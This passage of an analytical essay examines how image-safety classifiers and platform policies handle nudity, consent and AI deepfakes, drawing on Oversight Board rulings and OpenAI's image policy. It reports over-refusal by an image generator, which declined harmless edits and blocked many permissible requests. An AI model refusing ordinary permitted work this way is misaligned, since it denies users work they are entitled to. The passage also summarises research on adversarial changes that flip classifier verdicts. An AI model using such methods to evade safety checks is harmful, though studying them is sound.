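| Art removed by platforms | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues counted all the art as safe, so the first two rows are false positive rates. Private Detector looks best on art because it flagged less nudity in general, not because it was better at recognising art. It also missed more than a quarter of the pornography.

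The 143 works are not a fair sample of artistic nudes, because the collection includes only works that a platform had removed. Classifiers' false positive rates on them may therefore be higher than on artistic nudes in general. The rates on WikiArt may be too low, because some of its pictures are famous and the classifiers may have been trained on them.

All three classifiers flagged five of the removed works and passed 55. The five tended to show the body in the centre, with fewer objects around it, but were no more explicit than the 55. On WikiArt, all three flagged the same 11 of 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Composition and style evidently affected the scores, although neither has much to do with harm.

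Two of the classifiers also flagged female nudes on WikiArt more often than male ones. NudeNet flagged 8.3 percent of the female nudes and 5.5 percent of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 percent. OpenNSFW2 had no such gap, but only because it flagged more than a third of both.

### More training, or a little text

The researchers then trained the classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. All three became more than 95 percent accurate on new pictures from those two sources, but they still flagged about 40 percent of the art that platforms had removed. Private Detector did much worse on that art than before.

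Riccio and colleagues conclude that visual information may not be enough to separate this art from pornography. They may be right, but the training data could also explain the result. The classifiers' training examples of art were mostly older works, while the test images were contemporary works that were mainly photographs or looked like them. The classifiers may therefore have learned to classify paintings as safe and photographs as unsafe. Training on contemporary photographic nudes would test this, but such a collection is hard to assemble.

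Riccio and colleagues got better results by adding text. They used CLIP to compare each picture with five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", then labelled it according to the phrases it most resembled. This method flagged only 15.3 percent of the removed art and 2.1 percent of the WikiArt nudes, but it missed 17.2 percent of the pornography, compared with 4.2 percent for NudeNet. None of the pictures it missed showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and flattering light.

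The phrases were the same for every picture, so they gave the classifier no information about who made a particular picture or why. Its advantage came from CLIP's broader training and the researchers' choice of words. Older classifiers were therefore making mistakes they could have avoided using the pixels alone. The result doesn't show what would happen if a classifier also had the artist's caption, the kind of text that could reduce V(x).

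Any classifier may also be limited in what it can learn about this distinction. The Oxford English Dictionary, which Riccio and colleagues quote, defines pornography partly by the maker's intention to stimulate "erotic rather than aesthetic feelings". By that definition, two photographers could take identical pictures with different intentions, and only one of the pictures would be pornography.

### Most of the flags can be wrong

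A classifier can catch nearly all pornography and still be wrong about most of the images it flags. If an art-sharing website received 100 pornographic nudes and 900 artistic ones, a classifier with NudeNet's rates would flag about 96 of the pornographic pictures. It would also flag about 312 of the artistic nudes (34.7 percent) if they resembled the works that platforms had removed. Only 23 percent of the roughly 408 flagged pictures would then be pornographic.

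The result depends heavily on the kind of art and on how common pornography is.

| Pictures uploaded | Pornography flagged | Art flagged | Share of flags that are pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pornographic, 900 like the removed art | 96 | 312 | 23% |
| 100 pornographic, 900 like WikiArt | 96 | 72 | 57% |
| 900 pornographic, 100 like the removed art | 862 | 35 | 96% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A company that tested it on a pornographic website might reasonably conclude that its flags were almost always right, and then use it on an art website where three out of four flags were wrong. Raising the threshold would flag less of the art but miss more pornography. If the website has people review the flagged pictures, they could manage 408, but automatic removal would take down 312 harmless works to stop 96 pornographic ones.

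### Faces, babies and doughnuts

These classifiers also flag ordinary photographs. Leu and colleagues tested three of them on pictures from two large research collections, treating every picture as safe. The table shows the percentage each classifier flagged in the collection of 11,106 pictures gathered from the web and in a control set of pictures without people.

| Classifier | Women | Men | No people |
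|---|---|---|---|
| Five-category network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| CLIP with a trained classifier on top | 18.5% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Stable Diffusion's concept filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.1% |

Some of the gap may come from the pictures, because this collection had loose rules for inclusion and may contain more suggestive photographs of women than of men. In the other collection, which has more everyday scenes, the CLIP classifier flagged 5.1 percent of the women and 0.8 percent of the men. Most of the flagged women in the study were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. Many of the few flagged men had features people associate with femininity.

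To find out what had raised a score, the researchers covered random parts of a picture and recorded how the score changed. With the CLIP classifier, the area that most affected the score was nearly always a face. In one picture it was the face of a woman standing beside a man who was showing much more skin. Plausibly, the pornography in the training data mostly showed women, so the classifier learned to associate women's faces with pornography. Such a correlation would not show whether a particular picture harms anyone.

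Qu and colleagues found that two pictures can look the same to a viewer and still get opposite labels, another sign that scores don't simply track what a picture shows. They used the internal workings of five older classifiers to calculate imperceptible changes to pictures. The most effective method reversed the verdict on at least 99.7 percent of the pictures a classifier had labelled correctly. The vision-language model LLaVA was more robust, keeping its correct answer for 71 percent of real photographs and 59 percent of AI-generated pictures.

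### Photographs for a doctor

Leu and colleagues were particularly worried about pictures of children. Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 9.1 percent of those in the web collection. Many of the pictures of children that the three classifiers flagged showed babies undressed or wearing only nappies. Parents often take such pictures, and doctors sometimes ask for them.

In August 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged photographs in a San Francisco father's account as possible child sexual abuse material. The photographs, which his phone had copied to the account, showed his young son's swollen genitals. A nurse had asked for them before a video consultation, and the doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Google closed the account and reported the father, and the police opened an investigation. After searching the data in his account, they concluded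 that he had committed no crime. He had explained the infection to Google in an appeal, but the company refused to restore the account.

The software may have described the photographs accurately, since they were close-ups of a child's genitals. An abuser could have taken very similar ones. The father's differed because a nurse had requested them and a doctor received them, but the pictures showed neither fact. Google has people review flagged material before reporting it, but a reviewer who sees only the photograph can't know these facts either.

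The argument for judging child abuse material by its content is weaker for scans of family accounts than for image generators, because some harmless photographs closely resemble the forbidden ones. The possible harm is so great that a company may still be right to scan these accounts, but the harm varies greatly from case to case. This is a strong reason to ask the account holder for an explanation before closing the account, unless a child seems to be in immediate danger.

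### Consent leaves no mark

With sexual pictures of adults, the fact a classifier can't detect is usually consent. Suppose a woman sends her partner a nude photograph, and a year later he posts it on a public forum. She agreed to him having it but not to him posting it. If the files are identical, any score based only on their pixels will be the same.

Her expression doesn't settle the matter either. People can smile under coercion, and actors can pretend to be distressed. In a generated picture, the expression isn't even weak evidence, because a program invented it.

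A company also has to know whether the picture shows a real person. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, point out that there is no technical specification for when an AI-generated person counts as an "identifiable individual" under the Take It Down Act. Face recognition could suggest a name if the company had photographs of the right person to compare. But the company would have to try to identify everyone in the pictures it checked, which is itself a serious invasion of privacy, and a name wouldn't show whether that person had agreed.

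The woman can supply the missing information by complaining, and software can then find and remove exact copies of the photograph quite reliably. But the software is only matching a file that somebody has objected to, so it will be no better at detecting whether the person in the next photograph consented.

### Do models that read a policy narrow the gap?

Vision-language models have clearly improved on older classifiers in the range of pictures they can judge. Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on 10,146 pictures covering 11 categories of unsafe content, about half of them photographs from the web and half AI-generated. GPT-4V had the best overall F1 score, 0.709. Researchers often combine NudeNet with Q16, a classifier that detects "morally negative" pictures, and that combination scored 0.665 on the categories it could cover.

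GPT-4V scored much higher on sexual pictures (0.847) than on hateful ones (0.423). In the hate category, it wrongly flagged 42.5 percent of the safe pictures and missed 14.4 percent of the unsafe ones, including some swastika tattoos. Nudity is usually visible, but recognising hate often requires knowing what a symbol means and why somebody is displaying it.

A classifier can also apply a policy correctly and give a silly result. Qu and colleagues took their categories from the content policy OpenAI used for DALL·E in 2022, which listed pictures of "people experiencing health ailments" and of politicians among the content to avoid. Under that policy, the hospital's scar picture and the cartoonist's picture of the health minister with a chainsaw are both unsafe, and a more accurate classifier would flag them more reliably. OpenAI rewrote the policy in January 2024, but any written policy can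 contain a category that is too broad.

Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA further to build PerspectiveVision, a classifier meant to judge pictures against a given policy. They showed it the same unsafe picture with different policies. The correct answer was "unsafe" if the policy included the picture's category and "safe" otherwise. A hospital could therefore remove the health category and keep the others. On five outside collections of pictures, PerspectiveVision's average F1 was 0.836, slightly higher than GPT-4V's 0.830.

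More recent tests show that these models can miss even the context inside the image. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* describes 36,000 synthetic pictures that place unsafe content in varied settings, such as a naked person among a group of clothed people. Classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1 and 36 percent of the nude and sexual pictures. Newer models may do better, since the naked person is visible in the image.

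Even a classifier with better vision can't detect a use that hasn't happened yet. If a policy allows surgical nudity in patient leaflets, a vision-language model can apply that rule when it receives the leaflet or a reliable account of the customer. If it receives only the picture and a user's claim to work for a hospital, it can't rely on the claim, because anyone can make it. The advantage of these models over NudeNet is that they can use information about context when a company has it.

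### Who decides what the right answer is?

How well NudeNet performs on art depends on who labels the images. Riccio and colleagues count an artistic nude as safe, so they record a success when NudeNet passes one, while Qu and colleagues judge a picture by its content and intention, whatever its style, and record a failure. Qu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to repaint unsafe photographs as oil paintings, and NudeNet and two other classifiers generally recognised fewer of them as the style became stronger. They acknowledge that whether unsafe content remains unsafe in art is an open question. Until it is answered, we can't determine which study has the right error rate by measuring more accurately.

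Software, experts or the public may supply the labels. NudeNet was trained on about 160,000 pictures labelled by other software. For UnsafeBench, two of the paper's authors labelled each picture and a third decided when they disagreed. They worked from the same written definitions, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some researchers use a classifier's labels to decide which images are safe. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) generated thousands of pictures with ten Stable Diffusion models and called a picture safe if a commercial classifier from the company Hive put it in none of their chosen categories. They found that 35.5 percent were safe on average. That figure depends on both the generators and how Hive defines each category.

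*Whose View of Safety?* by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) is the largest study of public disagreement about generated pictures. It introduced the DIVE dataset, which contains the ratings used in Wang and colleagues' *Just a strange pic*. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. At least 20 raters, and sometimes 30 or more, judged each pair of prompt and picture, and their agreement score was only 0.24.

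That number overstates how much people disagree about pictures in general, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favoured pairs that had divided earlier raters, especially those with three votes for "unsafe" and three for "safe". But classifiers are most needed for these pictures, since people need little help judging the obvious ones.

Raters' backgrounds explained part of the disagreement. A randomly chosen woman had a 55 percent chance of seeing more harm to herself than a randomly chosen man saw to himself, where 50 percent would mean no difference. For a Black rater compared with a white rater, the chance was 57 percent. These differences are small, and the chances fell to 52 and 53 percent when people rated harm to others. But they can still change the outcome when a company relies on a few raters. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, simulated five-person panels of South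 Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 for bias that panels of everyone else usually passed.

Trained policy raters and two automated classifiers missed many pictures that the diverse raters found objectionable for bias. They also often disagreed with one another. The policy raters called 24 percent of the pictures unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma 25 percent and LlavaGuard, another vision-language classifier, 34 percent, but all three called the same picture unsafe in only 88 of 1,000 cases.

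### What were the raters judging?

The raters' comments suggest that a single score often mixed several judgments. Wang and colleagues found that people assessed the prompt as well as the picture, although they had been told to concentrate on the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others thought a bad prompt had led to a harmless picture. The interface encouraged raters to consider the prompt by showing it first and hiding the picture until they chose to see it.

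When a classifier is trained on such ratings but given only the pictures, some of its labels reflect words it never receives. It may then learn to flag an innocent visual detail that happened to accompany offensive prompts.

Some raters also treated technical faults as harm. Generators sometimes draw faces with misplaced features, and raters described these as "disturbing" even when nothing violent was happening. One thought a distorted face was a sign of pain, while another wrote that a picture with a similar fault was "not harmful at all". A developer who discards such ratings as complaints about quality could miss harm, because a frightening face in a leaflet for heart patients could distress them whatever caused it.

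Some of the disagreement probably came from raters imagining different uses. Those who worried that red paint would look like blood were estimating H(x,c) for a context without the description, while others judged the picture with its description, and neither group was mistaken.

Averaging people's ratings of how harmful a picture is hides their disagreement. If ten people give a picture 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, its average is 2. If five people give a second picture 0 and five give it 4, its average is also 2, but it may be harmless in some settings and very harmful in others. A developer who keeps all the individual ratings can send the second picture to a person who knows where it will appear.

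Even the full spread would only record the uses that raters imagined. They might worry about rare contexts or overlook common ones. None of them would be likely to guess from the scar picture that somebody's colleague had the same scar.

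## How do platforms and AI companies write context into their rules?

A company can write rules that depend on facts a picture doesn't show. For example, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, treats the same naked body differently in a medical post, a protest and an advertisement. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, publishes long rulings that show how well such rules work. The Board can order Meta to remove or restore a particular post, but Meta can decline its advice about the rules in general.

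### What Meta does with a nude

Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy, which the Board quoted in June 2026, sets out the rule for ordinary posts. Meta says it restricts nudity because some users are sensitive to it due to their culture or age, and because some sexual pictures show children or people who never agreed to their publication. Since Meta usually can't tell who agreed, it removes sexual pictures by default, including AI-generated ones, and then makes exceptions.

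| Picture and setting | What Meta does |
|---|---|
| Female nipples in a picture of breastfeeding or protest | Allows it |
| Female nipples or genitals in a health post | Adds a warning label |
| Nudity connected with gender confirmation surgery | Shows it only to adults, with a label |
| Genitals or female nipples in a post about famine, genocide or war crimes | Shows it only to adults, with a label |
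| A painting or sculpture that focuses on genitals or female nipples | Shows it only to adults, with a label |
| A photograph or generated picture of the same nudity, in no special setting | Removes it |
| Explicit sex in a health post, in a picture that doesn't look like a photograph | Shows it only to adults, with a label |
| Explicit sex in a health post, in a photorealistic picture | Removes it |

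The hospital could post the scar picture, with a label if it showed a woman's nipples. It could not post the explicit picture from its leaflet about sex after heart surgery, even with the medical advice beside it, because the picture is photorealistic. It could post a drawing of the same position for adults only. Meta therefore considers both content and context, but it gives a good purpose less weight the more a picture looks like a record of real people having sex.

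The exception for art covers only "real world art", such as photographs of paintings and sculptures. An artist who copies a generated nude onto canvas can post a photograph of the canvas, but the exception doesn't cover the generated file. If the artist prints the file, hangs the print in a gallery and photographs it there, the wording doesn't make clear whether the exception applies.

Meta's rule allows less satire than it once did. An earlier version let users post a close-up of naked buttocks edited onto a public figure. The current version has no such exception, though Meta sometimes lets adults see satire that would otherwise break the rule. The satire must mock or criticise the forbidden element itself, and Meta says it needs additional information or context to decide whether to allow it.

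Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* standard for advertisements is stricter than its rule for ordinary posts. It bars nudity and sexually suggestive poses, partly because people in many countries see the same advertisements. Meta could therefore allow a hospital's post but refuse to run it as an advertisement.

### A post about breast cancer

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of them with visible nipples. The written rules of Meta, then called Facebook, already allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer. But a classifier trained to find nudity removed the post without applying that exception, because the software failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" written on the picture in Portuguese.

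In *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, published in January 2021, the Oversight Board rejected Facebook's argument that there was nothing left to decide because it had restored the post. Facebook had done so in December 2020, after the Board chose the case, and the Board pointed out that the user had missed the whole October awareness campaign. Facebook had also asked the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether a person or a machine had made the decision. The Board accepted that a platform needs automation, especially to remove child abuse material quickly, but ruled that automated removal without safeguards was a disproportionate way to police adult nudity. Because the rule treats men's and women's nipples differently, the mistakes mainly affected women.

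Meta improved the software, and its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in one 30-day period in 2023, the changes helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that Instagram would previously have removed. This is a clever use of context because the words "breast cancer" only send a picture to a human reviewer, so a pornographer gains very little by adding them. If the words automatically protected the picture, pornographers would soon start using them.

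Meta declined to guarantee that users could appeal automated nudity removals to a person, as the Oversight Board noted in a later case about breast self-examination. Similar mistakes have continued. The Oversight Board (2025) overturned Meta's decisions in three of four nudity cases about images of Indigenous women. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta removed an educational video about vulvar anatomy in 2026 and restored it, behind a warning screen, only after the Board raised the user's appeal.

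### One cartoon, 215 appeals

When Meta's reviewers decide that a picture breaks a rule, they can add it to a matching bank. Software converts the picture into a string of data called a hash, then uses the hash to find and remove other copies. No rule on the platform comes closer to the view that the harm lies in the pixels, because the software treats every copy alike, regardless of the caption or who posted it.

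The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows the effects of a wrong first decision. During protests over a police killing in September 2020, a Colombian user posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later because a copy was in an image bank for criminal organisations. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before a picture entered that bank. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, also wrongly. The post had received three views and no complaints by then.

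Other users appealed 215 removals of the same cartoon, and 210 of the appeals succeeded. The successful appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later. Meta corrected the error only when the Board took the case. Meta also forbade the Board to publish the total number of removals, which was at least 215.

The cartoon broke no rule in any setting, so this was an ordinary mistake that software repeated many times. But a bank can lead to wrong removals even when its reviewers are right, because a journalist reporting on propaganda may post the same file as the propagandist. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine any banked picture whose removals users often overturn on appeal, and publish the banks' error rates for each rule. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* says the company's teams were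 developing ways to flag such pictures for another look.

### Two famous women

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) dealt with two AI-generated nude images. One resembled a public figure from India, seen from behind with her face visible, and came from an Instagram account that posted only AI images of Indian women. The other resembled an American public figure being groped. It appeared in a Facebook group for AI creations, with her name in the caption.

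Meta's nudity rule covered only the American picture, and only because it showed somebody squeezing the woman's breast. The rule then covered buttocks only in close-up, which the Indian picture did not show. Both pictures broke another rule, against "derogatory sexualized photoshop", which protects everyone from sexual edits they are unlikely to want. The American picture was already in a matching bank, so software removed it. A user reported the Indian picture for pornography and later appealed, but nobody reviewed the report or the appeal within 48 hours, and the system closed both. Meta had added the American picture to the bank because of news coverage, which private victims almost never get.

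The Board decided that Meta should remove both. It rejected warning labels because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing such pictures as well as from mistaking them for real ones. This reasoning places the harm in the use, and it fits Kugler and Pace's finding about labels. The user who posted the American picture said they meant to entertain people, but this did not change the decision. The Board thought Meta should focus on the lack of consent, since people post sexual deepfakes for many reasons besides harassment, including attracting followers and making money.

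But the evidence that the Indian picture was synthetic came mostly from the poster, who had labelled it as such in hashtags. The Board noticed that Meta would have left up a similar picture that lacked such clues. A rule that relies on honest captions works badly because it gives people who post sexual deepfakes a reason to hide how they made them.

The Oversight Board contrasted these nudes with an altered picture of candidates in that year's American elections, which Meta had removed under the same rule and then restored. *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) shows that a rule broad enough to cover every unwanted sexual edit will also cover some political mockery.

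### A woman who had closed her account

Private victims are harder to protect. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two people reported it for pornography. One of them later told the Board that the video was an AI-generated imitation of a friend, who had not consented and had already closed her account. Meta's software had flagged the post as possibly harmful the day after it appeared, but no person looked at it until the Board asked about it.

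Meta's experts then left the video up for adults. Under its rule on intimate pictures, Meta removes a picture only if it is non-commercial and private, shows somebody nearly naked or in a sexual pose, and comes with some sign that the person didn't consent, such as a vengeful caption or a complaint from the person shown. Meta said that it had no indication the woman was real, because she had not complained, and that it would have removed the video if she had.

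The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) overturned the decision in June. The Board called AI impersonation "non-consensual by default" and asked Meta to treat it as a sign that consent is missing. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) replied in September that this was unworkable because people sometimes share flattering, nearly nude AI pictures of themselves.

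Meta's objection is a good argument against treating every AI-generated picture as non-consensual, but the Board's proposal was narrower. That proposal is nearly circular. A woman who generates a picture of herself isn't being impersonated, so once a reviewer knows that a video is an impersonation, the question of consent is mostly settled. Meta lacked someone whose word it would accept about consent. It doesn't rely on ordinary third parties because it can't verify that they speak for the person shown, and a malicious stranger could use false reports to remove pictures that a couple or a model had chosen to share.

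The Board suggested letting users name trusted friends in advance who could report for them, which Meta is considering. This might not have helped a woman who had already left Instagram, and some Board members wanted Meta to accept reports from any account holder who recognises somebody without an account. A simpler improvement, which the Board also recommended, would be to add a box marked "sexual AI impersonation" to the reporting form. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* says that the user explicitly reported an impersonation, but the Board's account says that the original reports were for pornography. If the Board is right, Meta never received the most important fact in the case, that the content impersonated someone, and the box would have let the user report it.

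The Integrity Institute also distinguishes between showing somebody sexually without consent and fabricating their likeness at all, which it considers a violation of autonomy even when the image isn't sexual. Kirkpatrick's position is similar, but Meta's rules only partly cover such fabrication. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a doctored news interview in which a young volunteer for women's health seemed to announce an official post and give diet advice while eating junk food. Meta left the video up because its rule against unwanted manipulated pictures doesn't cover invented conduct. On 17 September, the Board ordered Meta to remove it as bullying.

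On the same day (the date is from the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, 2026), the Board ordered Meta to remove a video of a British Labour politician. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* describes her appearing to welcome refugees even if they commit rape. The reason the Board gave was hate speech against refugees, so it based its decision on what the video said about them rather than on the use of her face.

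### OpenAI changes the question

The owner of an image generator has to decide whether to make a picture before anyone posts it, so it can't wait for a caption or a complaint. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, its head of model behaviour explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to trying to prevent real-world harm (Jang, 2025).

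In one of Jang's examples, the model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being either was offensive. OpenAI would now allow swastikas in some educational or cultural settings, while working on better ways to detect their misuse. It kept stricter rules for children. Jang also objected to weighing a joke against its worst possible misuse, because the people prevented from making harmless pictures are easy to overlook.

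OpenAI offered an opt-out list for adults, famous or not, whose likeness the model could produce. This assumes people consent unless they object, the reverse of what the Board later recommended for sexual impersonation. Both defaults can be right, because few people who would accept a picture of themselves in a spacesuit would accept a sexual one. But an opt-out protects only people who know about it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) remarked that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or to be unaware that they could.

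Competition may also have influenced OpenAI. The Decoder noted that rivals such as xAI imposed fewer restrictions. Less than a year later, xAI was limiting Grok's edits of real people in revealing clothing. That rule depends on what the picture shows and whether the person is real. Midjourney banned certain words and blocked pictures of Biden and Trump, regardless of why the user wanted the picture.

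OpenAI's own tests give some idea of how often stricter safeguards block permissible pictures. In an automated test of its 2025 image generator, filters alone kept 96.9 percent of cases free of forbidden pictures and allowed 89.9 percent of permissible requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, those figures became 97.5 and 83.0 percent. Per thousand requests of each kind, the extra refusals stopped 6 forbidden pictures and 69 permissible ones.

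Suppose again that a harmful picture does twenty times as much harm as a harmless one does good. The extra refusals would be worthwhile if half of all requests were harmful. If only 1 in 10 were, these refusals would block more than 100 permissible pictures for each forbidden one and do more harm than good.

By September 2026, OpenAI said it had moved its evaluations from checking pictures against a list of categories towards judging the risk of real harm. The table breaks down its results for the version of Images 2.5 whose overall figures appeared earlier. All the prompts were attempts to produce forbidden pictures.

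| Subject of the prompt | Permissible picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture that would have reached the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Politics | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
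| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

Most political prompts, unlike the sexual ones, led to a picture that OpenAI permits. The safeguards missed a larger share of cases in the wrongdoing category than in any other, perhaps because a picture that helps someone commit a crime can look ordinary. Small differences in the last column mean little because the samples differ in size and the automated labels contain errors.

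Under "Other", OpenAI lists religious satire and fabricated depictions of real people among the things to guard against. Read literally, that could cover the minister with the chainsaw, which is hard to reconcile with Jang's account of creative freedom. The 2026 document also has no figure for harmless requests refused, so readers can't tell from it whether the more permissive approach has lasted.

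### The case for ignoring context

Reviewing context takes time. Meta has over 15,000 reviewers, according to its page on nudity. If each worked eight hours a day and spent five minutes on each case, they could decide 1.44 million cases a day. OpenAI's users make 4 billion pictures a week. If 1 in 100 of those reached Meta, that would be 5.7 million a day from one company's generators. Most would need no review, but the calculation shows why Meta lets software make so many decisions and closes some reports unread.

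Contextual rules can also be hard to understand and apply consistently. Meta assessed the video of the woman in the tight dress under three rules, and counted her as nearly naked under only one of them. This was sensible, because the rule on intimate pictures also requires a sign that consent is missing, so Meta can include lingerie there without removing every lingerie photograph. But ordinary users can't be expected to work this out. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims remove sexual deepfakes, told the Board that it had never heard of the rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop".

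People also lie about context, mostly in predictable ways. Someone who wants to keep a picture online will claim that it is medical, artistic or a joke, and someone who wants it removed will claim that the subject never consented. A company should therefore give more weight to statements that count against the person making them. If an uploader gloats over a former partner in a caption, that is good evidence of malice, because the uploader had nothing to gain by inventing it. The label "for educational purposes" is poor evidence of an educational purpose, because it helps the uploader keep the picture online.

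These are strong arguments for blunt rules where mistakes do little harm or harmless uses are rare. They are weaker for nudity, because a blunt rule removes cancer advice and misses dangerous pictures that show no nudity. Experts told the Board that in some conservative communities, a fake picture of a fully clothed woman with a man can lead to forced marriage or violence. In one reported case in Pakistan, an 18-year-old woman's father and uncle shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man spread online.

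### Age limits, checks and marks

A company can limit who sees a picture without removing it. Age limits and warning screens work well against what Feinberg called offence, because they let people avoid a picture they would dislike. They do much less for someone the picture wrongs. The woman in the Instagram video gained almost nothing when Meta hid it from teenagers, because the people most likely to know her were adults.

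A generator's owner could instead check who its customers are. A hospital with a verified account could then request surgical nudity without being blocked by a filter, and a stranger who claimed to work there would be refused. But the check would not establish what would happen to the picture, and the reader who jeered at a colleague took their picture from a genuine leaflet. It would also be hard to extend the check to artists and cartoonists, who need no licence. A company that verified them would have to decide who counts as an artist, and Jang had argued that AI company employees should not be arbiters of what people may create.

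Instagram can use the metadata or watermark that OpenAI adds to identify a picture as synthetic, even when the caption doesn't mention AI. In September 2025 Meta wasn't yet detecting such metadata in videos at scale, and the person who posted the video of the woman in the tight dress hadn't disclosed using AI, so the video had no label. The Board has asked Meta to read these marks and show them clearly to users.

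When the harm is deception, a label may be most of what viewers need. Particle.news' *Oversight Board Overturns Meta Decision, Urges Dedicated AI Rules* reports that the Board criticised Meta for not putting a "High Risk AI" label on a fake war video of Haifa with more than 700,000 views. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, wants Meta to label pictures whenever they might reasonably mislead a significant part of the public, not only when the risk is particularly high.

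A mark that labels a sexual picture as AI-generated can't show who is in it or whether they agreed. The mark is much more informative when a friend of the woman shown in a video reports it, because a platform that knows the video is synthetic has less reason to think she filmed it herself. A missing mark proves little, since people who run their own generators can leave it out. A mark could also include the prompt, which would sometimes reveal exactly what the user wanted. But that would expose every user's prompt to anyone who received the file, and people who knew that platforms read prompts would word them with that in mind.

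### Who waits during an appeal?

Appeals let platforms hear from the people who know an image's context best. The Brazilian user knew that the pink picture was about cancer, and the friend knew that the woman in the video was real. But the Brazilian user's appeal, over a picture for an October campaign, didn't succeed until December, and the system closed the appeal about the Indian picture without anyone reading it. StopNCII.org, a service that Meta supports, lets adults submit the hash of an intimate picture before they have to track down each copy. It helps only with pictures the victim already has, and a generator can produce a new one in seconds.

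While an appeal is pending, either leaving a post up or hiding it could harm someone. A nipple in a health post is unlikely to hurt anyone in the two days before a reviewer sees it, so Meta could leave such posts up until then. But if somebody says that a sexual video is a fake of their friend, her family and employer may see it within two days. Hiding the video until a person has checked it would delay an honest poster by two days, during which the poster could show that the friend consented.
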